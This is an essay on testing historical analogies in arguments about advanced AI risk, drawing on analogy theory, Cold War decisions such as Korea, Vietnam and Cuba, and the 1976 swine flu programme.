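# How to Check Historical Analogies Used in Arguments About Advanced AI Risk

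## What a historical analogy claims, and how AI risk arguments use one

A historical analogy is an argument that a conclusion about a past case also holds for a present or future one because the two are alike in some respects. Such arguments are common throughout the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Writers compare AI with nuclear weapons, electricity, and the small expeditions that conquered empires in the Americas, and they reach opposite conclusions about how much danger there is. These comparisons are hard to judge until someone writes out their parts.

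In *Horses*, the AI researcher Andy Jones uses the history of engines as an analogy for AI. Jones says that steam engines date from about 1700 and that engines then got 20% better every decade for two centuries. For the first 120 years, they had no noticeable effect on horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Jones concludes that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly.

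The *source case*, the past case from which the conclusion is drawn, is the American working horse in the age of engines. The *target*, the situation to which Jones applies it, is people in the age of AI. The *mapping* lists what corresponds to what. Engines correspond to AI systems, horses to human workers, and the farmers and hauliers who bought tractors and trucks to today's employers. The shared features are a machine that keeps improving and a long period in which the improvement hardly affects those who do the work. The conclusion inferred from these features is that people could lose their place in the economy within a couple of decades and that the smooth trend beforehand would give little warning.

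Writing the argument out this way shows premises that can be challenged, such as the horse figures. Counts of horses and mules on US farms show a fall of about that size, but it took some forty years from 1920, so the decline was less sudden than the argument made it sound.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the general form of an analogical argument. A source S and a target T share certain known features, and S has a further feature Q, so T also has Q or something similar to it, Q\*. The premises can all be true and the conclusion false. Good and bad analogies have the same form, and nobody has produced an acceptable formal rule for telling valid analogical inferences from invalid ones, so a checker has to examine the content of each analogy.

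### Likenesses, differences and unknowns

The usual vocabulary for analysing analogies comes from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, who in the 1960s built on terms that John Maynard Keynes had used in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains her three terms using her stock example, which compares gas molecules to billiard balls. The *positive analogy* consists of the properties the two things share, such as having mass. The *negative analogy* consists of the properties they do not share. For example, billiard balls have colours and molecules have none. The *neutral analogy* consists of the properties that might or might not be shared, such as whether molecules scatter off one another as balls of the same size would. The conclusion of an analogical argument always starts in the neutral analogy, because if people already knew that it held for the target,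 they would not need the argument.

Hesse liked to put the two cases in side-by-side columns. Here is Jones's argument in that form, with some differences a critic might add.

| Engines and US horses (source case) | AI and human workers (target) | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Engines improved decade after decade | AI systems improve year after year | Positive |
| Horses did a few kinds of work | People do very many kinds and learn new ones | Negative |
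| Horses had no say in how owners used engines | Workers vote, bargain and own property | Negative |
| Engines became cheaper than horses at nearly all their work | Not yet known | Neutral |
| Horse numbers collapsed | Demand for human work collapses | Neutral; the conclusion at issue |

Each row compares the two cases, and each column shows how the facts within one case are connected. Hesse held that these vertical connections must be causal. The connection in the left-hand column is causal, because owners stopped breeding and feeding horses once a machine did the same work for less. The same cause would work differently in the right-hand column, because employers do not breed their workers. Cheap AI might cut wages or employment, but it would not shrink the population in that way. The analogy can therefore support at most Q\*, a collapse in the demand for labour, and not Q.

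A difference between the source case and the target is a *disanalogy*, and it is relevant only if it affects whether the conclusion carries over. The number of similarities or differences matters little. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces Hesse's simplest table, which compares the Earth and the Moon to consider whether there are humans on the Moon. Both are spherical, and one could list any number of other similarities, but they would not support the conclusion that humans live there, because people need air and the Moon has no atmosphere.

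### Surface and structure

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different elements, whether or not the elements look alike. *Surface similarity* is likeness in visible features such as actors, vocabulary or drama. A planet and a round ball share it, in an example from Gentner and Markman's *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, but it is nearly useless for predicting what the planet will do. *Structural similarity* is likeness in the causal relations that produced the outcome. Holyoak, in *Analogy*, illustrates it with electrons in a circuit and passengers in a crowded subway tunnel: a resistor slows the current as a narrow gate slows the crowd, though electrons do not resemble passengers. Even a good structural match yields only guesses about the target, and Gentner and Markman stress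 that someone must check these separately.

The distinction matters because people recall past cases largely by surface similarity. In a 1980 experiment that Holyoak describes, college students read a story about a general who could not send his whole army down one road, so he split it into groups that converged on a fortress from several directions. A few minutes later, they had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without burning the healthy tissue around it. The solution, like the general's, is to use several weak rays from different sides. About 10% of students found it without the story, and about 20% found it with the story but no hint. When the experimenters said that one of the earlier stories might help, the figure rose to about 75%. Most of the students could use the precedent, but most did not think of it without a hint.

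Critics objected that memorising stories for a psychologist is unlike ordinary life. Later researchers therefore used popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that participants had already seen by choice, and asked for an analogy that would persuade someone. Gentner reports that 70% drew on the film when the new situation resembled it on the surface, and 30% when only the structure matched. In mitigation, she adds that surface and structural similarity often go together in everyday life, and that experts get better at recalling cases by structure within their own field. But such expertise helps little here, because people who know a great deal about AI are seldom also experts on arms control or the history of farming.

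So the precedents people think of first for AI are likely to be the vivid ones. For example, the title of Garton Ash's *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026) immediately brings to mind a flash and a ruined city. That image does not help readers judge whether AI could cause harm through anything like the chain of events that led to the bombing of Hiroshima.

### One case or many

Jones argues from a single past case and the mechanism in it, while other writers argue from a list of cases. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) quotes six earlier warnings, from the claim after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation to Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that nothing could prevent a strategic nuclear war. None of the predicted disasters happened. Mueller treats current talk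 of a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade as the next warning in the series.

He relies on a *reference class*, a set of past cases that he treats as the same kind as the target, and its *base rate*, the share of those cases that had a given outcome. His class is something like "prominent warnings of catastrophe", of which zero out of six came true, so he does not need to show that AI resembles poison gas.

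If each of the six warnings had a 10% chance of coming true, independently of the others, the chance that all six would fail would be 0.9^6, or about 53%. A record like Mueller's is therefore slightly more likely than not even if such warnings deserve a 10% probability. It is strong evidence against Morgenthau, who allowed for no doubt, but hardly any evidence against the people Mueller is writing about. Mueller partly concedes this when he jokes that if the world is still here in ten years, they can say they were 90% right. Thirty failures would be stronger evidence, since the chance of that many is about 4%, but someone would have to decide which thirty warnings belong in the class. Mueller's six already differ in kind, since one forecasts a war with the Soviet Union and another says only that wars had been growing more intense.

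A single analogy fails when the mechanism does not carry over to the new case, while a reference class fails when its members are not the same kind of thing, or when someone has picked them because of how they turned out.

### How common these arguments are, and what they have changed

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI. He sorts them into five groups, based on whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what side effects it has. Maas uses "analogy" and "metaphor" more or less interchangeably, and much of his list (black box, alien, stochastic parrot) has nothing to do with history. A minority are past cases: nuclear weapons, electricity, fire, the internal combustion engine, and the industrial revolution.

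Writers still use that minority often. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found 43 scholarly works that draw explicitly on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute) groups AI with electricity and the internet, and *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) draws its analogy from the pandemic.

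Such comparisons have affected law and policy. For more than ten years, the US military described the internet and related systems as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. According to LawAI, this framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command and affected how international law came to apply to cyber operations. When American courts decided censorship cases about search engines in the mid-2000s, they tended to reason by analogy to newspaper editorials. This favoured the search companies, because US law protects an editor's choice of what to print.

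The same dispute over mapping has reached the courts in AI copyright suits, where a good deal of money depends on it. Artists suing the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called these systems sophisticated collage tools, saying they keep compressed copies of the pictures they learned from. Opponents replied that the models store no such copies, and compared them instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. If the collage analogy is right, the makers have copied other people's work, but if the inspector analogy is right, copyright law may not cover the training at all, or may allow it as fair use.

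The effect of the analogies themselves is harder to judge. Officials who already wanted a larger military role online may have liked the word "cyberspace" for that reason, so a history of the term cannot easily show whether the word influenced policy or just suited what they already wanted. The LawAI review cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The first group was more inclined towards policing and punishment, and the second towards public-health measures. The framing shifted some opinions, but the majority in both groups still preferred law and order.

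### Why people turn to history for this question

In most sciences, an analogy is only a starting point. In the 1930s, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also kill pain as morphine does. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed this, and after that the analogy no longer mattered. Archaeologists often can't run such tests. To interpret odd marks on the necks of ancient Peruvian pots, they looked at living potters, who mark their pots to identify them in a shared kiln. Nobody can ask the ancient potters what their marks meant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a case where analogy may be the only way to find an answer.

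Researchers can test existing AI systems, but nobody has yet observed a society living with machines that outperform people at most intellectual work, and there is no way to run a trial of one first. Governments and companies still have to decide now about regulation, release and the pace of development. If they wait to see what happens, they may act too late, a concern expressed in the headline of The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026). *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* (Dobie, 2026) therefore looks at how people responded in the past to warnings that their own behaviour could destroy them. Theory and the extrapolation of trends can help too, but they also rely on assumptions about how technologies and societies behave, and many of those assumptions come from past cases that nobody has named.

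Political leaders have often decided whether to go to war without checking their historical precedents. The checks have a natural order. The first is to state exactly what the precedent is supposed to show, because one sound case may prove that something can happen but is far from enough to give a probability. Some analogies make no prediction. For example, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, analyze a comparison between machine learning and drug development and conclude that it yields a research strategy worth trying. The second check is to gather cases by a rule that does not depend on their outcomes. The third is to ask whether each difference between the past cases and AI would interrupt the cause that produced the outcome. The fourth is to ask whether somebody chose the precedent because they already wanted its conclusion. Only then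 is it worth combining the cases into a forecast and asking what experiments have found about whether this kind of structure improves forecasts.

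## How political leaders have misused historical analogies

In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the historian Ernest May found that beliefs about what history teaches often influence foreign policy makers, who "ordinarily use history badly" (quoted in History News Network's *History and Military Policy*). They take the first analogy that comes to mind, seldom look for a second, and do not ask how the first might mislead them. May thought they could learn to do better.

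One of May's cases is the American decision to fight in Korea. The United States had pulled its troops out of South Korea in 1949, and its military chiefs had judged that the country had little strategic value. When North Korea invaded in June 1950, President Harry Truman flew back to Washington. He later recalled thinking on the flight of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, which aggressors had seized in the 1930s while the democracies stood by. Within a week he had committed ground troops. May concluded that the memory of the 1930s had outweighed strategic calculation. That may be right, but the invasion was also new information. Even without the analogy, officials might have inferred from it that the Soviet Union and its allies were more willing to use force than they had thought.

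In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked where leaders get their analogies. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) lists several of his answers. Politicians draw on what they lived through, on the events that marked their generation, and on the last war their country fought. None of these has much to do with whether the old case resembles the new one. A review in The Cove, an Australian Army website, highlights Jervis's view that people who want to learn from history should pay less attention to what happened and more to why.

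In 1956, the British prime minister Anthony Eden used an analogy with Hitler to argue for action against Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who had seized the Suez Canal. Eden had been foreign secretary in the 1930s, and in 1938 Britain and France had agreed at Munich to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, which did not satisfy him. Eden wrote to President Eisenhower that Nasser's seizure of the canal was "the opening gambit in a planned campaign" to drive the West out of the Arab world. He anticipated the objection that it would be better to wait until Nasser had shown his intentions, and answered that the same argument had prevailed in 1936. This made the analogy almost impossible to refute, because even if Nasser attacked no neighbour, he could still be compared to Hitler at an early stage. Eisenhower was not persuaded. Britain invaded anyway but withdrew under American pressure,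 and Eden resigned within months.

### Korea and the Vietnam decisions of 1965

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong set out exactly what an analogy contributes to a decision, which neither May nor Jervis had done. He used declassified documents and interviews with former officials to study how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers took the United States into a full-scale war in Vietnam. He argued that officials use an analogy for six tasks. The first three are working out what kind of problem they face, how much is at stake, and what to do. The other three are judging whether each option will succeed, whether it is morally right, and what dangers it carries.

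The analogy that Khong thought mattered most was the Korean War. The right-hand column shows what officials could infer from it.

| Task | Inference from Korea, 1950–53 |
|---|---|
| Define the problem | A Communist North is attacking a non-Communist South |
| Assess the stakes | Very high, because unopposed aggression leads to more |
| Suggest a course | Send American troops |
| Predict success | Good, since American troops saved South Korea |
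| Judge morality | Right, as it defends a victim of aggression |
| Warn of dangers | China may enter the war if the United States pushes too far |

The last row shows why Khong thought the analogy could explain the form of the intervention as well as the decision to intervene. In late 1950, as American forces in Korea approached the Chinese border, China sent in hundreds of thousands of soldiers and drove the Americans back. Officials who remembered this wanted to fight in Vietnam without provoking China.

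In July 1965 President Johnson had about 75,000 troops in South Vietnam or on their way there, and the South Vietnamese government was losing the war. He described five options to his advisers. He could withdraw. He could keep the force at its present size and probably watch the position worsen. He could send the 100,000 or so additional troops his commanders wanted by the end of the year, without putting the country on a war footing. He could send those troops and also call up the reserves and declare a national emergency. Or he could use the heavy bombers of the Strategic Air Command to try to force North Vietnam to submit.

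The Korean analogy counted against withdrawal because the stakes were high and the cause was just, and against continuing the current policy because only a large American force had saved South Korea. It also counted against the two most forceful options because they were the most likely to bring China into the war. Johnson chose the remaining, middle option. Khong gave the same kind of explanation for Johnson's February decision to bomb North Vietnam in gradually increasing raids rather than in a fast and heavy campaign.

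George Ball, Johnson's under secretary of state, had already challenged the comparison in October 1964, in a long memorandum arguing that South Vietnam was not Korea. In Korea, the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate and alongside troops from many other countries. The South Korean government had been stable, while South Vietnam's kept falling to coups. South Koreans had come to the war fresh, while the Vietnamese had been fighting for almost twenty years. The Korean War began when an army of about 100,000 crossed a border, whereas the infiltration into South Vietnam had been slow and supported what much of the world saw as a rebellion.

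That last difference was probably the most damaging, because South Korea survived when an outside army pushed the invaders back over a border. If many of the fighters come from the villages they are fighting in, there may be no border to push them over. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) makes a point that critics of the Vietnam War tend to miss. It argues that outside Communist powers really did direct the Korean conflict, to the point of eclipsing local aims. Officials had therefore read that war correctly, but they wrongly applied the same reading to a conflict with indigenous roots.

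Ball preferred the precedent of France's defeat in Vietnam, which had ended at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered him in June 1965 with a memorandum on whether the French analogy was useful. Bundy also listed differences, arguing that France had been fighting to keep a colony, with a divided public and weak governments at home, while the United States was helping an independent state. Both men knew how to test a precedent, but each tested the one whose conclusion he rejected.

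### Whether the analogies caused the decisions

Khong called Vietnam a hard case for his claim that analogies influence decisions as well as justify them. Johnson's officials also used Munich and Korea in speeches defending the war, so a sceptic can argue that the analogies served only to justify it. Officials had other strong reasons to fight, since they wanted to contain communism and protect American credibility, and Johnson feared the political damage of losing a country to the Communists. If analogies affected the choice even here, they probably affect decisions elsewhere too.

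In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder argued that statesmen and societies shape the lessons of the past to suit themselves more than those lessons influence them. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* likewise describes leaders who "reason in reverse", citing lessons to sell policies they are already committed to for other reasons.

Khong's main reply is that officials used the same analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade. At a closed meeting in July 1965, for example, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, asked his colleagues whether they could not see the similarity to the West's indolence at Munich. Korea was also an awkward precedent for anyone who only wanted to win public support for a war, because it had ended in a stalemate, killed tens of thousands of Americans and helped drive Truman's party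 from office.

Officials' private use of analogies is good evidence that analogies are not only for the public, but it does not show that they changed anyone's mind. Officials write memoranda to persuade each other and the president, so a private analogy may still be advocacy. Lodge, for example, was arguing against Ball when he mentioned Munich.

The political scientist Gavan Duffy made a different objection in *Give Structure Its Due* (2001), an article on the same Vietnam decisions. He argued that explanations based on how individual officials reasoned give too little weight to the structure in which they acted. Khong had already responded to this kind of argument in his book. A general commitment to containing communism may explain why the United States intervened, but it is compatible with several of the five options, and the analogy helps explain why Johnson chose a particular one.

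The answer is less convincing against the explanation that domestic politics drove the decision. In the summer of 1965, Johnson was trying to get a large programme of social legislation through Congress. Withdrawal would have exposed him to attack for losing Vietnam, and mobilisation would have taken money and attention from the programme. A president who had never thought about Korea could therefore have settled on the same middle option. The Korean analogy better explains the constant worry about China in the documents, which has little to do with Congress. It is reasonable to conclude that the analogy influenced how officials saw the war and what they feared, but that nobody can say how far the decision depended on it.

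Later cases are just as mixed. Mumford argues that since the attacks of 11 September 2001 leaders have increasingly used analogies as ideological justification, for example by comparing Saddam Hussein to Hitler. But one of his own examples is evidence against this. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, President George W. Bush complained in a National Security Council meeting the day after the attacks that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War, which he considered the wrong analogy. Bush was thinking of Vietnam, as were Colin Powell, his secretary of state, and Donald Rumsfeld, his secretary of defence, but they drew different lessons from it. Bush worried about losing public support, Powell about the lack of a coherent plan, and Rumsfeld about pauses in the bombing.

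In 2009, the White House and the Pentagon disagreed about the war in Afghanistan and drew on different histories of Vietnam (Brookings, 2016). White House officials who doubted the case for a larger war, including President Barack Obama, read Gordon Goldstein's *Lessons in Disaster*, on the folly of step-by-step escalation in Vietnam. The Pentagon favoured Lewis Sorley's *A Better War*, which argues that the American military had found a successful approach late in that war. When each side reads the history that suits it, Snyder's account seems more accurate than Khong's.

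Dan Reiter's 1994 study of small states offers better evidence that experience can drive policy, because it did not start with a famous decision. It examined how these states chose between alliances and neutrality after each of the world wars. A state's own experience in the last war predicted its choice well, and much better than the level of outside threat did. States whose policy had served them badly tended to switch. Governments that only wanted to justify a choice they had already made would have had no reason to follow this pattern.

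### 1918 and the swine flu programme

Leaders also reason from precedent on matters that involve no enemy or war. In January 1976 a flu outbreak at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, killed one recruit. Laboratory tests found a swine flu virus in him and a few others. Scientists at the time believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people worldwide, including half a million in the United States. *The Swine Flu Affair*, by Neustadt and Fineberg, reconstructs what followed. It was written for the cabinet secretary responsible for health, who wanted lessons for the next time.

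By March investigators had found thirteen sick soldiers and perhaps 500 more recruits who had caught the virus and resisted it. They could trace every human case found elsewhere to pigs. On 10 March an expert committee met at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. Most members seem to have put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they kept these figures to themselves. Hardly any expected one as deadly as 1918's, though nobody could rule it out. Doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many of the 1918 victims, and the virus had been mild when last seen in people in the 1920s.

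Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, warned Washington in a memorandum of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and cited the death toll of 1918–19. Two days after that, the secretary of health, education and welfare, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that according to projections the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He had apparently doubled the 1918 toll because the population had doubled. Within five days, an unspoken chance of perhaps one in ten had become a definite prediction of a pandemic as severe as that of 1918.

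The two questions needed separate answers. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and the chance that a pandemic would be as deadly as 1918 was also 2%, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500. Multiplied by Mathews's million deaths, that gives an expected toll of 400. If both chances were 20%, the expected toll was 40,000. These figures leave out milder pandemics, but they show how much depended on the experts' private estimates, which nobody asked them to write down. Vaccinating the whole country was clearly worth the cost at the higher toll, but at least open to argument at the lower one.

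Personal memories of the 1918 flu pandemic helped shape how officials responded to the virus. When Mathews's staff heard about it, their meeting turned to stories of 1918. The assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, and his deputy had both heard grim stories of that year from their fathers. Mathews bought copies of a new history of the pandemic for his colleagues and gave one to President Gerald Ford. He later said that any probability of a pandemic above zero was enough to justify acting, because no politician could tell voters afterwards that he had saved the money.

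Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population against a pandemic that never came. Congress voted $135 million, and inoculations began on 1 October. They stopped on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. Doctors monitoring the programme had found an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and sometimes fatal illness, among those vaccinated.

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the programme as insiders. They say that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and compared the threat with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and that a member of Mathews's staff raised the fear of another 1918 with the White House. This account is hard to reconcile with Sencer's own memorandum, which mentioned 1918 in the second of its opening facts. Their argument that it is better to overreact than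 to underreact when lives are at stake is stronger, since the absence of a pandemic does not show that the precaution was foolish.

The milder pandemics were also poor guides. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected influenza specialists, inferred a cycle of exactly eleven years from the dates 1946, 1957 and 1968. Three dates give only two intervals, which is weak evidence for a cycle.

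The precedent did most harm to the design of the programme. Manufacturers had to order eggs within weeks to have any vaccine ready by the autumn, but the decision to inject it could have waited. Russell Alexander, a member of the expert committee, asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him. CDC staff had already dismissed stockpiling because they thought air travel would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. In their closing chapter, the National Academies' *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that officials could have made a second outbreak of a stated size the trigger for mass vaccination. Under that rule, officials would have had the vaccine ready but, because no such outbreak followed, would not have given it to 40 million people.

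### Why poor precedents come to mind and stay there

Khong explained the errors of 1965 with three findings from psychology that also fit 1976. The first is *availability*: people judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Korea was recent, and Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, had been in charge of East Asia at the State Department when that war began. The French defeat was more recent, but it had happened to another country. In 1976, a catastrophe that several officials had heard about from their fathers was much easier to picture than a virus that infects a few soldiers and then disappears, although the second was more likely.

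*Representativeness* means judging whether something belongs to a class by how much it looks like a typical member. Vietnam looked like Korea because both were Asian countries divided into a Communist North and a non-Communist South. The Fort Dix virus looked like the 1918 virus, and it had infected young soldiers, a group that had died in large numbers in the 1918 pandemic. But soldiers in a crowded camp catch most circulating infections, so these cases were little evidence of how the virus would behave outside the camp.

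People tend to keep a belief even after the evidence for it has been discredited, which psychologists call *perseverance*. Jervis's first hypothesis in an early article was a related one, that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already have. This is why bad analogies persist. Ball's colleagues, for example, read his list of differences, argued with him about it, and kept using the Korea analogy.

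It is hard to show from documents that a superficial likeness changed someone's judgement, so the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested this in an experiment, reported in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked 42 political science students to recommend an American response to an invented crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democratic neighbour. All the students read the same essential facts, but the irrelevant details varied. In one version, refugees fled in railway boxcars and the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, they fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall. Students who read the first version, which recalled the Second World War, were more inclined to recommend intervention than those who read the second, which recalled Vietnam.

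In two similar studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches gave imaginary players higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. The coaches and writers knew their subject well, so the effect is not limited to beginners. But the samples were small, and nobody in the foreign policy study had staff, intelligence reports or a colleague like Ball. Gilovich showed that irrelevant cues can change a judgement, though he did not measure how often they do so in a real cabinet.

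### Whether the record is as bad as it looks

Scholars mostly study decisions that went wrong. Khong wrote about Vietnam, May finished his book as that war was ending, and Neustadt and Fineberg were commissioned to study the swine flu programme because it was in trouble. Choosing cases by their outcomes skews the conclusions, and nobody has drawn a random sample of decisions and counted how often an analogy helped or did harm. The literature shows that intelligent and well-informed people can misuse history and do great harm, but not that policymakers ordinarily misuse it, as May claimed.

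The cases listed in *Learning and foreign policy* (Levy, 1994) suggest a more varied record. American presidents and a British prime minister invoked Munich over Korea, Suez, the Cuban missile crisis, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Suez and Vietnam were disasters for those who started or escalated them. South Korea survived, but with terrible losses. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and Iraq left Kuwait. The Munich analogy would therefore look harmful in a study of only Suez and Vietnam but wise in a study of only Cuba and Kuwait. None of the five outcomes shows whether the adversary really resembled Hitler.

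The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the best-known case in which leaders may have used history well. On the first day, most of President John F. Kennedy's advisers favoured an air strike on the missile sites without warning. Under Secretary of State George Ball and the president's brother Robert objected that this would be another Pearl Harbor, with the United States in Japan's place. Kennedy had recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, on how the European powers stumbled into war in 1914, and did not want anyone to write a similar book about him. He chose a blockade, although an air force general, Curtis LeMay, told him it would be almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich.

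In the Cuban missile crisis, officials used several precedents that supported different choices, and they had almost a week to argue about them in secret. They used the Pearl Harbor comparison to judge whether a surprise attack was right and how the world would see it, not to predict what the Soviet Union would do. But the doubt about Vietnam applies here too, since Robert Kennedy may have disliked the air strike before he thought of Pearl Harbor. The peaceful outcome was also partly luck, so it cannot prove that the reasoning was sound.

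The swine flu programme also led to a less dramatic use of history. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release flu vaccines that his department had withheld because of Guillain-Barré syndrome. He consulted experts and authorised a limited resumption for people at high risk. He then asked for a history of the affair, remembering a report that Richard Neustadt had written for President Kennedy about a cancelled missile. Califano looked for where decisions had gone wrong, which is a more modest use of the past than assuming it is about to repeat itself.

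Inboden agrees that policymakers often misuse history but thinks their critics oversimplify how they use it. Some uses are predictive, some are prescriptive, and others concern a nation's sense of identity. The charge of bad forecasting applies mainly to the predictive uses. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2016) considers analogy the most common way policymakers use historical knowledge, and gives an example in which one analogy led to the next. Memories of the First World War influenced the American response to the Balkan wars of the 1990s, the Balkans influenced policy on Libya in 2011, and Libya influenced policy on Syria. Later officials may inherit an error made early in such a chain without having examined the first case.

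### Whether policymakers can learn to do better

May believed that officials could learn to use history better, and in the 1980s he and Neustadt taught them to list likenesses and differences before relying on a precedent. Khong doubted that such training would help much, because he thought the errors come from the way people ordinarily think. People recall cases by their surface features, use them to interpret whatever comes next, and hold on to them when challenged. Johnson's advisers were also well informed. Bundy had been a dean at Harvard and Rusk a college professor, and they had Ball's list of differences nine months before the July decision.

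Garfinkle (2001) is more hopeful, arguing in *How to Learn Lessons from History* that people who know more history have more analogues to choose from. That would help someone who knows only Munich, but it would have helped less in 1965, when the president's advisers knew of the better precedent but explained it away. More knowledge can also produce more disagreement. George, a political scientist who spent much of his career trying to draw usable lessons for diplomacy from history, observed that experts often cannot agree on the lesson of a particular case.

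Khong's pessimism rests largely on one group of officials who were deciding under pressure and whose reputations were already tied to a policy. He did not test whether training works. Ball's failure shows that a correct list of differences may not be enough when it arrives late and comes from a known dissenter. The same list might have had more effect if Johnson had asked all his advisers for one on both Korea and France before any of them had taken a side.

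## Stating exactly what a precedent is supposed to show

A slogan such as "AI is like nuclear weapons" has no conclusion, so nobody can check it. The first step is to rewrite it as an inference that could be wrong.

The online post *analogy bank for ai safety* offers a template: B leads to C, A is like B in the relevant ways, so A leads to C too. In its example, AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, so governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes. The phrase "in the relevant ways" covers nearly everything in dispute. Governments regulate cigarettes because smoking kills people and nicotine is addictive, and they mostly do it with taxes, age limits and advertising restrictions. Anyone who uses this precedent for AI has to say which AI harm corresponds to lung disease and which of these rules would reduce it. The conclusion also needs to be more specific, because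 almost any law about AI would count as regulation.

An inference that people can check has four parts:

1. a mapping of the actors, objects and relations that matter
2. the mechanism that produced the outcome in the source case
3. the claim that the same mechanism works, or will work, in the target
4. a conclusion definite enough that someone could later find it false

Writing out these parts usually makes an analogy harder to defend. In 2025, opponents of a peace deal that would give Ukrainian territory to Russia compared it to the Munich agreement. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) points out that this commits them to a view about which differences don't matter, such as Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons. They may be right, but they have to argue for that view, which is much harder than just saying that Ukraine is another Munich.

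### Neustadt and May's method

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May used the failures they had studied to design a routine for officials. Officials first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear, and what they are presuming. They list the similarities and differences between the present and the past only after they have done this.

A review of the book in The New York Review of Books describes a case in which the error was in the "presumed" column. In the summer of 1979, satellite photographs confirmed that Soviet troops were in Cuba, while President Jimmy Carter was trying to get the Senate to ratify SALT II, an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union. Officials knew that the troops were there, and presumed that they had arrived recently, in breach of the understandings that followed the missile crisis of 1962. Nobody asked when they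 had come. They had almost certainly been in Cuba since 1962, and Kennedy had let the matter drop. By the time the administration found this out, ratification had been delayed for months and the treaty had lost many supporters. Carter withdrew it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The treaty might have failed anyway, but the quarrel over the troops was unnecessary.

To catch mistakes like this one, Neustadt and May recommend a timeline that starts at the earliest date that seems to matter. They also borrowed a habit from Avram Goldberg, who ran a New England grocery chain. Goldberg asked his managers to tell him the story instead of asking them what the problem was.

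Two other questions address what went wrong in the 1976 response to swine flu. Officials should ask what odds they would put on the outcome they expect. The expert committee had given odds only in private. Officials should also ask what new evidence would change their minds about a presumption, which Neustadt and May call Alexander's question, after committee member Russell Alexander.

According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), May also thought that officials who could not name at least three likenesses and three differences should discuss the analogy further. The number is arbitrary, and a list does not show which differences matter, but this rule of thumb makes people write down points against their own side.

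The method is most useful when it shows that a precedent supports less than people think. In June 1950, Truman believed the 1930s had taught the democracies to stop aggression early. Stated exactly, the lesson was to drive back the invader and restore the border, which the League of Nations had failed to do. It did not support taking over the invader's own territory. Yet Truman sent his forces into North Korea that autumn, and China entered the war. Neustadt and May supported his decision to defend South Korea and thought that a list of similarities and differences might have dissuaded him from invading the North. It might have, but Truman also wanted to show the Republicans that Democrats could roll back communism, and a list would not have changed that.

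A mapping needs to specify dates as well as actors. In 1965, McGeorge Bundy argued that the United States was not repeating France's war in Vietnam. He compared the United States with the France of 1954, which had half a million troops in the field and was close to defeat. The New York Review of Books suggests that France in 1950 or 1951 was a fairer match. Bundy could also have asked whether America in 1968 might look like France in 1954.

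The nuclear analogy for AI has the same ambiguity. It can refer to the years before 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory, to the American monopoly just after the war, or to the treaties of later decades. Hatz finds that early works mostly looked at the 1940s, while more recent ones tend to use later stages of nuclear history.

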